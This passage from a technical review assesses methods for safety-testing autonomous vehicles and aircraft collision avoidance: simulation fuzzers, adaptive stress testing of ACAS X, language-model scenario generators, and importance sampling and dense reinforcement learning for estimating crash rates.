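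Foresee's changes are larger than "slightly" implies. One gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from anywhere in the simulator's range. Naziri and Stocco consider the results realistic because they stay within CARLA's limits, but those limits also allow a driver to suddenly turn the wheel all the way. Some of the resulting crashes may be due more to the other vehicle's steering than to a fault in the car under test.

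*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng et al., 2025) presents Causal-Fuzzer, which builds a graph connecting what is around the car, what the car does and what goes wrong. It then mostly changes the vehicles with the most influence, rather than, for example, a car in the opposite lane that affects nothing. In tests of Apollo, it scored 98.4 for the diversity of violations, compared with 42.4 for the best rival. That comparison favours Causal-Fuzzer, because the score counts new combinations in the graph and only Causal-Fuzzer was designed to find them. Its speed is better evidence, since it needed 32 scenarios on average to find the first critical one, while the best rival needed about 72.

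Better seeds can help as much as a better search. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents TrafficComposer, which turns a written description and a photograph into a simulated scene, using a language model to read the text. The researchers tested six driving systems on 120 of these scenes and found 37 failures. One scene can cause several systems to fail, so fewer than 37 scenes may have caused these failures. Two existing fuzzers found 33% to 124% more failures when seeded with the scenes than with the same number of original seeds.

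### What a failure count means

Each of these tools beat its rivals in its own developers' experiments. Yang, Zhou and Chen ran a more neutral comparison in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, giving five fuzzers the same starting scenes, failure rules and ten hours per run. These are the average numbers of distinct violations for InterFuser, an end-to-end driving network, on two CARLA maps.

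| Fuzzer | Town01 | Town05 |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 34 | 63 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 63 |
| SAMOTA | 27 | 26.5 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 81 | 65.5 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 116 |

The ranking of the fuzzers depends on the map. DriveFuzz found almost twice as many violations as AV-Fuzzer in Town01 but no more in Town05. TM-Fuzzer ranked third in Town01 and clearly first in Town05, probably because it creates traffic around the moving car and Town05 has multi-lane roads with room for that traffic.

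Results also varied on a single map. In tests of LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, SAMOTA found 10 violations from one set of starting scenes and 50 from another set made in the same way. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting scenes. But they ran each fuzzer only once per set, and fuzzing is partly random, so a second run from the same scenes might have differed just as much.

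Yang and colleagues' count of distinct violations can include the same fault many times, because they merged two violations only if they were of the same type and occurred within 30 metres and 10 seconds of each other. A car that cuts the corner on every right turn adds a new violation at each junction. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a count can shrink when people look for causes. Its fuzzer reported 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests of Apollo. Sorting them by Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data left 156 distinct cases, which manual analysis reduced to 15 causes. The researchers wrote fixes for four of the causes, and those failures disappeared, which suggests that they had identified those four correctly.

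High violation counts can also come from minor errors that are easy to trigger. Crossing a lane line was the most common violation in all three systems that Yang and colleagues tested. DriveFuzz found the most lane crossings, with 176 for InterFuser, but only 10 of those runs also included a collision. TM-Fuzzer found 148, and 29 of those runs included a collision. DriveFuzz selects any scene with a violation for further changes, so it can spend hours producing variations of a minor mistake.

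Some reported failures are not the car's fault. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of TM-Fuzzer's reports by hand and blamed other road users for 13, including 12 of the 34 collisions. They then wrote simple filters that count a collision against the car if the impact is at the front, or at the side while the car is moving, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind. A lane violation counts only if it lasts longer than five seconds.

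In a new run, the filters reduced the share of false alarms from 61% to 12.5%. Much of that improvement comes from a change in what counts as a false alarm. Twelve of the 22 false alarms were lane violations, mostly brief ones, whereas the hand check had accepted all 44 lane violations as genuine. The collision filter is more convincing because it removed seven of the nine false collision alarms and kept all eight genuine collisions. However, it would still discard a collision in which the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

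DriveFuzz, by Kim, Jeon and colleagues, instead counts as bugs four failures to avoid a reckless driver approaching from the side or behind. The sensors had detected these vehicles, so the car could perhaps have moved out of the way. Including such crashes makes sense as a list of missing features for developers, but a tool that counts them will look better than one that filters them out.

Nearly all the results come from open-source or research software, so it is hard to know how far they apply to commercial cars. Autoware qualified to run driverless vehicles on public roads in Japan in 2017, but CARLA's built-in driver is much simpler and lacks stability control, which is common in ordinary cars. Problems in the connection between the driving software and the simulator can also be mistaken for bad driving. Yang and colleagues switched off red-light checks for Autoware because its traffic-light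 module didn't work properly with CARLA. The methods should transfer to commercial systems more easily than the numerical results, since many scenario fuzzers need only a simulator they can control and a record of how the car moved.

### Was the low rating fair?

In 2019, before AV-Fuzzer appeared, Ebert and Weyrich rated fuzzing low for coverage and effectiveness but high for efficiency. They were probably thinking of security tests of messages and interfaces.

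The minus for effectiveness looks too harsh if it refers to finding faults. Hutchison and colleagues had already reported their 150 bugs in 2018, and DriveFuzz later found faults in every layer of Autoware, from sensing to steering. The rating is fairer if effectiveness means validating a complete system, because searching for failures doesn't measure how often they occur on the road.

The minus for coverage still seems right, because nobody has a good way to measure which situations a fuzzer has tried. Code coverage doesn't work. On InterFuser, the five fuzzers' coverage differed by only 0.05 percentage points, while their average violation counts ranged from 27 to 85. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the map the car has driven. TM-Fuzzer's car drove 97% of Town01 and 47% of Town05. This measure is more informative, but it doesn't show what the car met on those roads, such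 as whether it met a cyclist.

Efficiency depends on what the tester fuzzes. Naziri and Stocco cite earlier results in which DriveFuzz found 19 violations in six hours and AV-Fuzzer found 50 failures in 1,000 simulations. Someone then has to examine each one. The plus for efficiency is easier to justify for message fuzzing, because more than half of ASTAA's bugs came from testing parts of a system separately, often without a full simulation. A developer with only a few days for fuzzing should probably start with message fuzzing.

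## Using optimisation and learning to find failures

Fuzzers choose their next test largely by chance, while optimisers rely more on a score for how close each earlier test came to a failure. The two overlap, since DriveFuzz also keeps its lowest-scoring variations, but optimisers can work on long sequences of events. Some optimisers search specifically for failures likely to happen in real traffic.

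### Failure as a cost

Engineers call this number a cost, and the search minimises it. Corso and colleagues write c(x) for the cost of a sequence of disturbances x, and count any run whose cost falls below a chosen threshold as a failure. The usual cost for collisions is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the system under test and whatever it might hit. For more complicated rules, testers can use the robustness score.

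A search that only minimises miss distance soon produces useless crashes. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Testers therefore favour likely disturbances over unlikely ones. One formula for this is

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x)

where p(x) is the likelihood of the disturbances and λ is a weight that the tester chooses. The formula is awkward for long runs, because p(x) is a product with one factor per time step and can be as small as 10⁻¹⁷. Next to a miss distance of several metres, such a number has no effect unless λ is enormous. Adding up the logarithms of the factors avoids this problem. Another option is to ignore likelihood until the search finds a failure, and only then look for likelier ones. Some testers also add a penalty when other road users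 break traffic laws.

### Searching with only a final score

Evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation need the least from a simulator. They send it a complete sequence of disturbances and get back one score, so they work even when the simulator's internal state is secret or hard to extract.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a group of scenarios, combines parts of those that came closest to causing a failure, makes random changes and repeats. It can handle many inputs, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst case. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the test easier even though a completely different scenario would cause a crash. Simulated annealing, another optimisation method, reduces this risk by sometimes accepting an easier test.

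Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how close each untried scenario will come to failure and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then tests a scenario that is predicted to come close to failure or whose prediction is very uncertain. It suits simulations that take minutes each, and it also works when results vary slightly between runs. But the usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many parameters or many runs.

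Both methods choose the whole sequence at once, which makes long runs difficult. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses six numbers per time step for one simulated pedestrian crossing a road: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's sensors. A 100-step run therefore requires choosing 600 numbers.

### Building a failure step by step

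Tree search chooses disturbances one at a time and reuses promising beginnings. Monte Carlo tree search follows good known choices from the start of a run, adds one new choice, finishes the run with random choices, and uses the result to update the value of each choice along the way. At each point, it picks the choice with the highest value of

Q + w√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average result after that choice, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried the choice, and w controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for rarely tried choices, so the search doesn't settle on one choice too early.

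Tree search needs a simulator that can restart, advance step by step and repeat a sequence exactly, because the search returns to an earlier point by replaying everything before it. Long runs are difficult because the tree can become too large. A related method, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks random target states and pushes the simulation towards them. It needs access to the simulator's state and a sensible way to measure the distance between two states.

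Reinforcement learning trains a policy, often a neural network, that takes the current situation as input and outputs the next disturbance. Training makes the policy more likely to output disturbances that lead to failures. The method suits long runs and simulators with some randomness of their own. The standard version needs the simulator's state after every step, although some versions use only the history of disturbances. The main drawbacks are that the method needs many simulations and that training is complicated and sometimes unstable.

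### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. It treats the choice of disturbances as a game with rewards, which either tree search or reinforcement learning can play. Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each step, where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the situation at that moment
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance

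Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the most likely failure gets the highest total of any failure. If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than any harmless run. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure. Without the miss distance, all harmless runs would look equally bad, and the search would be little better than random sampling.

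In a hypothetical case, a car is 40 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 m/s. A pedestrian is 4.2 metres from the kerb and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The car drives half a metre from the kerb and, like the one in Koren and colleagues' test, ignores anyone who isn't yet on the road. The car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the pedestrian steps out, and needs 6.25 metres to stop.

The search can change the pedestrian's speed once a second. These changes are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, so the penalty for a change of z standard deviations is z²/2, apart from a constant that is the same for every path. The bonus for a crash is 1,000.

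| Pedestrian's path | Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | Result | Likelihood term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking at 1.4 m/s | 10.0 m | Car stops 3.75 m short | 0 | −3.75 |
| Slows to 1.3 m/s | 7.7 m | Car stops 1.44 m short | −0.13 | −1.57 |
| Slows to 1.2 m/s | 5.0 m | Hit at 16 km/h | −0.50 | 999.50 |
| Walks for 2 s, stops for 1 s, then runs at 2.4 m/s | 4.2 m | Hit at 21 km/h | −96.50 | 903.50 |

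Slowing the pedestrian a little improves the reward, so the search slows them further and finds the crash in the third row. That crash exposes a real weakness, because slowing from 1.4 to 1.2 m/s is ordinary behaviour and a careful driver would have noticed someone walking towards the kerb.

The fourth row shows a problem with the likelihood model. Under the normal distribution, this path is more than 10⁴¹ times less likely than the third, but people do stop near a kerb and then run. AST would therefore return the third crash and not the fourth.

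In Koren and colleagues' test, tree search and reinforcement learning both found collisions by exploiting the fact that the car ignored people off the road. Reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur and needed fewer simulation steps, but the comparison wasn't quite even because only reinforcement learning received the simulator's state.

Their penalty for unusual behaviour, log(1 + M), where M is the distance from average behaviour, is also only a stand-in for likelihood. One jump of 12 standard deviations receives a penalty of about 2.6, while twelve deviations of one standard deviation each receive about 8.3 in total. Under a normal distribution, the jump would be far less likely than the twelve small deviations, so a search with this penalty can select one violent movement over a series of small ones.

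### What AST found in ACAS X

Researchers first used AST on ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace TCAS, an older collision avoidance system for airliners. When two aircraft are roughly 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS (breaches of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule). The developers wanted to know how the remaining near-collisions could happen.

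*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of an early prototype. The FAA had supplied it as a compiled program, so the search controlled only the random seeds, which determined how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked the worst manoeuvres it could find, so this figure is not an accident rate. In the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search failed to find one.

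Several of the near-collisions began with an instruction that became wrong before the pilot acted on it. In one, the system told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its instruction, but the pilot's delay in responding again left too little time to avoid the near-collision. In other cases, an aircraft turned unusually fast, a pilot at first did the opposite of what was instructed, or an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they passed. Nearly all the near-collisions had more than one cause.

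With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25% of encounters. In some, all three received instructions to fly at the same vertical speed, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs, so each one could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, but the search had no information about it, which is good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

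The sudden dives are less convincing because the simulated pilots didn't react to ACAS X's warnings about nearby traffic, which normally come well before it gives an instruction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the chance of such manoeuvres. A search that rewards likely failures can still favour unrealistic ones if its model of what is likely is wrong.

The likelihood values can rank variations of one encounter but are a poor way to compare different encounters. The altitude-crossing encounter has a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. An encounter with a fast turn has a value of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times as high, although the researchers describe it as operationally very unlikely. The two runs lasted 36 and 48 seconds, so their values are products of different numbers of factors, and neither value includes the likelihood of the starting positions.

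The researchers also compared tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time. Tree search found clearly more near-collisions. This is a fair test of whether the search algorithm helps, because only the search method differed.

A later version, differential AST, runs two systems side by side and rewards runs in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. It is useful for comparing ACAS X with TCAS, or an update with its predecessor. Other researchers have applied AST elsewhere in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested part of a commercial flight computer that was still in development. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies AST to a version of ACAS X for small drones. In *Safety Validation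 for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) used it on a system trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart.

### Language models, generated scenes and teams of agents

Generative models learn from many examples to produce new text, images or traffic. Testers can use them to write starting scenarios for a search or to create input images for a driving system. A written scenario needs a simulator that can run it, and generated images must be realistic enough for the driving system to respond as it would to real camera images. These models fail when their output is impossible or inconsistent. Their scenarios also don't automatically include a measure of how likely they are to occur.

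*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, a tool that uses a language model to turn traffic laws into tests. SLaFE extracts the road users, locations and forbidden action from a law. It then converts these into fixed categories and uses them to build a starting scenario. An evolutionary search changes the traffic in the scenario to guide the car towards a place where it would break the law, such as an occupied pedestrian crossing. The search also shares promising tests between laws with similar scenarios.

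The researchers tested Apollo on ten Chinese and US traffic laws and gave each tool three CPU hours. SLaFE produced violations of all ten laws, VioHawk of nine, and no other tool of more than three. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz produced none, which isn't surprising because they mainly look for collisions and basic violations. Four of the ten laws concern illegal parking, so the number of laws violated is a poor measure of danger.

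SLaFE took an average of 5.1 minutes to find a violation of each law, compared with 9.0 for VioHawk. But Liu and colleagues timed each law from when SLaFE found a violation of the previous one, so work on one law could shorten the recorded time for the next. When they stopped SLaFE from sharing tests between laws, it found violations of nine laws and took 8.6 minutes on average, almost the same as VioHawk. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from sharing tests. The language model may be more valuable for saving people from writing scenarios by hand.

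*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for failures between several programs, or agents. One agent uses a language model to write scenarios with fog, rain or darkness. A second compares each run with an undisturbed version of the same scenario, and a third decides which scenarios to explore further. The agents exchange results through a shared store. The table shows failures per 100 scenarios.

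| Set-up | Motorway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents, working together | 52 | 52 |
| Scenario writer and comparer, without coordination | 14 | 58 |
| Scenario writer only | 12 | 38 |

Coordination helped a lot on the motorway but not at the roundabout. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds of testing, so chance may explain some of the differences. For example, adding the comparer without coordination raised the roundabout's collision rate from 6.8% to 11.5%, although this agent only judges runs and shouldn't affect how many crashes occur. The tests also used a simple rule-based driver in a basic simulator, which represented bad weather as errors in the car's estimates of position and speed. The results therefore give little evidence of how the method would perform on a real driving system.

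Neither study included a comparison with random search on the same budget. Liu and colleagues compared SLaFE with other fuzzers, and Gu and colleagues compared their system with reduced versions of itself. Random choice can be surprisingly good, as it was in the SimFusion study, so developers of complicated test generators should always compare them with it. The ACAS X study included this comparison in 2015.

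Learned world simulators also generate the scenes themselves. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples from 2025. The first lets the driving system drive in ordinary traffic, then chooses a risky but plausible and smooth path for another vehicle. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, turns the new traffic into realistic camera images for a second run. The second example, SafeMVDrive, uses a model that handles images and text to pick the most dangerous nearby vehicle, generates a collision or near-collision, and produces matching videos from several cameras.

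Generated images could reduce the mismatch between computer graphics and real photographs, but they create a new kind of false alarm. If the generator draws a distorted cyclist and the car doesn't brake, the cause may be the distortion rather than a fault in the car.

### What practitioners thought of the research

Song and colleagues wanted to know whether academic methods like these are useful to a car maker. They worked with 21 practitioners at one company, including system architects, engineers and testers. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars.

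Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving systems. Five practitioners, including one of the original four, then rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. Two questions scored highest, at 4.4: how end-to-end designs change verification and validation, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The question of how to check whether simulations, including generated ones, are credible came next, at 4.2. Two questions about how much scenario coverage is enough scored lowest, at 2.8.

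The researchers searched for work on the top two questions, found 1,389 different papers and chose 17. Sixteen were about generating difficult scenarios, and only one was about completeness. They summarized each paper as a short rule ("to achieve this, apply that") and presented the rules to all 21 practitioners. The practitioners' verdicts fall roughly into four groups.

| Verdict | Papers | Examples and reasons |
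|---|---|---|
| Useful or close to current work | 9 | Calculating the hardest situations a car can still handle; coordinated traffic that reacts to the car; clothing patterns that confuse the car |
| Promising but hard to adopt | 3 | AutoFuzz, because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that testers can't freely change; the two scene generators, because they have many complicated parts |
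| Doubtful realism | 3 | Two reinforcement-learning methods that reward broken requirements; tiny changes to pixels that a real camera might never record |
| Not in use or not a priority | 2 | Traffic deadlocks; a pedestrian trained to cause collisions |

The practitioners generally preferred methods that used real traffic data or limited the search to plausible behaviour. They took the clothing patterns seriously because they had seen similar failures, in which a pedestrian's clothes blended into the background and the system missed part or all of the person. They already used methods similar to one paper's method for estimating the probability of rare failures, but found them difficult to use with many parameters.

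Complexity was the other main obstacle. Even simple scenarios have many parameters, and the practitioners often couldn't tell which ones a paper had varied. They asked for a common framework for comparing methods, which is reasonable because many tools outperform others only in their own developers' experiments.

The practitioners in the paper on completeness liked the idea of finding recorded examples of each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and generating plausible variations. But they didn't know what coverage to aim for, how much was achievable, or how coverage related to safety.

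These are first impressions from practitioners at one company, who judged the tools from summaries without trying them. The paper doesn't report how many of them held each view. Their verdicts are also somewhat inconsistent, because they doubted two methods that reward broken requirements but considered the collision-seeking pedestrian useful for adding scenarios, although it too is rewarded mainly for causing failures. Still, their concern about realism is well founded, since engineers have limited time to investigate failures.

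### Many failures or likely ones

A search that ignores likelihood usually finds failures faster, because it can use extreme behaviour. This helps early in development, but later it can overwhelm engineers with crashes that no one could prevent. Strongly favouring likely failures avoids this, but the search may then keep finding the same weakness and miss rarer ones.

Lee and colleagues' reward for AST treats all failures as equally serious, so once the search has found one, it looks only for likelier ones. It would favour a common low-speed bump over a slightly rarer fatal crash. Testers who care about harm could make the bonus for finding a failure depend on impact speed, but they would then have to decide how to weigh severity against likelihood.

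One of the methods in Song and colleagues' review, OSG, lets the tester choose the level of risk. It uses real traffic data to estimate how natural a scenario is, measures the scenario's danger separately, and combines the two according to the chosen level. It also searches different parts of the scenario space in parallel, which should reduce repetition. The practitioners considered this approach well founded. Reporting naturalness and danger separately would help engineers decide which failures to fix first.

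### Blind spots that the tester and the system share

A search can't find a failure that depends on something its simulator leaves out. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors made no errors and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. The search therefore couldn't find a near-collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction.

The risk is greater when the tester and the system under test learn from the same material. Suppose a company trains both its driving network and its scene generator on recordings that contain hardly any wheelchair users. The network may fail to recognise them, but the generator will rarely include one, so the tests won't reveal the problem. Generating more scenes would hardly help. If a system learns to drive in a simulator that makes wet roads too grippy, a search in the same simulator won't show that it brakes too late in the rain.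 Two language models with similar training data may also miss the same situations when one writes the tests and the other helps drive the car.

Testers can reduce this risk by using a second simulator, recordings from another region, or scenarios based on accident reports. They can also check the search by withholding a list of known failures from it and counting how many it finds. The ACAS X search provided an unplanned check of this kind when it found a coordination problem the team already knew about.

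## Estimating how often the system fails

The number of crashes a search finds depends mostly on how the tester searched. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested commercial self-driving truck software in a simulated motorway scenario where a car cuts in ahead of the truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. When they drew these errors at random from their noise model, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model trained to generate varied failures produced them in 3.1%.

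The tests that gave 94.6% and 3.1% ran the same software, so neither figure is its crash rate. The 2,000 random runs are better evidence, but that many runs without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 0.15%.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs p(x), the model of how likely each disturbance is in real operation. The tester must also know how much more often each disturbance occurred in the search than it would in real operation.

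### Weighting the failures

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and the system under test crashes in 1 of every 10 such runs and in no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 runs.

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws disturbances as often as they occur in real operation and counts the failures. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, its square root. If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, this requires about 10 million runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that plain sampling may take billions of runs when the failure probability is 10⁻⁹.

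Importance sampling makes the dangerous disturbances more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), and gives each failure a weight:

P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of runs, and the term in curly brackets is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes the front car brake hard in half the runs, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

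| | Plain sampling | Hard braking in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with hard braking | 1,000 | 500 |
| Failures expected | 100 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Typical error | 10% | 14% |

About 1,900 weighted runs would reduce the error to 10%, roughly 5,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs. The tester could even make the front car brake hard every time, but the estimate would then leave out failures that happen without hard braking. The method gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero for every possible failure.

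The ideal q(x) would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural likelihood. A single run would then give the exact failure rate, but building this q(x) requires already knowing that rate, so testers approximate the distribution instead. In the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe, the tester starts close to the natural distribution, treats the most dangerous 1% to 20% of runs as failures, shifts q(x) towards them and repeats. Testers can also learn from earlier versions of the system, which fail more often but in related ways.

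Long runs make the weights unstable. When the tester chooses a disturbance at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If every ratio in a 100-step run is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, and if every ratio is 1.1, it is about 14,000. A few runs can then determine the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by using a neural network to set the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current situation. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

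### How a precise estimate can be badly wrong

The 14% error in the table accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in p(x). If real drivers brake hard in 1 run in 2,000, the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, five times the estimate.

A cause of failure that is missing from the simulator is harder to notice. Suppose low sun affects 1 run in 1,000 and makes the system crash in one of every 20 of those. This raises the true failure rate from 1 to 6 per 100,000 runs. If the simulator doesn't model the sun, the estimate stays at 1 per 100,000. Ten million weighted runs would shrink the statistical error to about 0.14%, but the estimate would still be one-sixth of the true rate.

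The simulator can also include a cause of failure that the tester didn't plan for. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road in 1 of every 10,000 runs without hard braking, and the system hits it half the time. This also adds 5 failures per 100,000. The tester has about 500 runs without hard braking, so the chance of seeing at least one of these crashes is about 2.5%. In 39 out of 40 test campaigns, the estimate is around 1 in 100,000, six times too low. In the other one, the crash has a weight of about 2 and the estimate jumps to about 200 in 100,000, more than 30 times too high. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average over many campaigns is correct, and most testers run only one campaign.

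Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that such underestimates can pass standard diagnostic checks. Corso and colleagues recommend looking for large weights. This is good advice, but a tester who looks only at failures may find a large weight too late. In the example, every failure has the same small weight until a car from the side road causes a crash.

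As a simple precaution, testers can check the ordinary runs separately. Five hundred failure-free runs without hard braking rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% in those conditions, and that limit is 600 times the estimate. The small error in the table is therefore meaningful only if the tester has other evidence that the system almost never fails without hard braking.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier that may label safe disturbances as dangerous but never labels dangerous ones as safe. This guarantee holds only if making a dangerous disturbance more extreme never makes it safe. That assumption is doubtful for driving, since Li and colleagues found autopilots that passed a hard test but failed an easier version of it.

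The truck study shows how little testers may know about p(x). Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring them. They used random position errors that grow with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a car 50 metres ahead, and treated this as the worst that a safety specification would allow. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe as in their tests if its sensors meet the specification. This doesn't necessarily follow, because software can average out random errors but not a smaller error that is always in the same direction. Their noise model is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but a failure rate calculated from it wouldn't be the truck's failure rate on the road.

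### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a chain of more common events. Corso and colleagues describe the same idea under the name multilevel splitting. If c is the smallest gap between the cars in a run, and the thresholds ε₁, ε₂ and so on get steadily smaller until the last one means contact, then

P_fail = P(c < ε₁) × P(c < ε₂ | c < ε₁) × … × P(c < ε_K | c < ε_{K−1})

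where the vertical bar means "given that". A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each.

Suppose now that the front car can brake with any strength, so that harder braking gradually narrows the gap. The tester does 1,000 runs at natural frequencies and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, the largest of which becomes the first threshold. The tester copies the 100 runs until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly, using a rule that preserves the natural likelihoods and rejects any change that takes the gap back above the threshold. After five such rounds, the threshold has fallen to zero, meaning a collision.

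This takes about 5,000 runs. The error would be about 21% if the runs in each round were independent, but it is larger in practice because copies of the same run resemble each other. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 22,500 runs. That is more than importance sampling needed in the earlier example, but the tester didn't have to know in advance that hard braking was the danger.

Subset simulation needs a score that gets worse as a failure approaches. If the driving software freezes after an ordinary journey, the scores of similar journeys give no sign of the freeze. The early rounds will probably discard those journeys, and the final estimate will be too low. Arief and colleagues include subset simulation among the general-purpose methods that lack a full guarantee.

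### Dense reinforcement learning

The best-known attempt to make importance sampling work in continuous traffic is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues started with simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real drivers. Most vehicles behave naturally all the time. In a dangerous moment, the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Each crash then gets the usual importance-sampling weight.

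Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. Crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data contains no useful information about them. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments when the other vehicles' actions could not noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joined up the rest. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in that task, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

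A network that collects its own training data can learn to avoid crashes that are hard to evaluate, because its reward is higher when the estimated crash rate varies less. In one experiment, this led to an underestimate of the crash rate. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made the hostile move 1% of the time.

The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

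| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The result for 400 metres of motorway is the most convincing, because Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million tests in natural traffic. The system crashed in 0.32% of the tests with trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, but the weighted crash rate matched the natural one. At that natural rate, the 234 million tests would have produced only about 37 crashes, so they can confirm the match only to within roughly 30%.

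The abstract claims a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The upper end comes from the track tests, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. To keep the number of laps manageable, the researchers replaced the traffic model based on real drivers with a simpler one, so the resulting crash rates don't describe real traffic. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests didn't measure how well it could detect other vehicles. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times is a better summary. This figure excludes the training of the network, although the trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

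The simulation contained moving vehicles and different road layouts, but its disturbances didn't include weather or road damage. In Michigan Engineering (2023), Feng suggests the method could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, though the paper's experiments all involve cars.

### Matching the simulation to real crashes

Simulated traffic that looks normal can still have the wrong crash rate, because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that also uses dense reinforcement learning and addresses this problem by matching its accident rate to real statistics.

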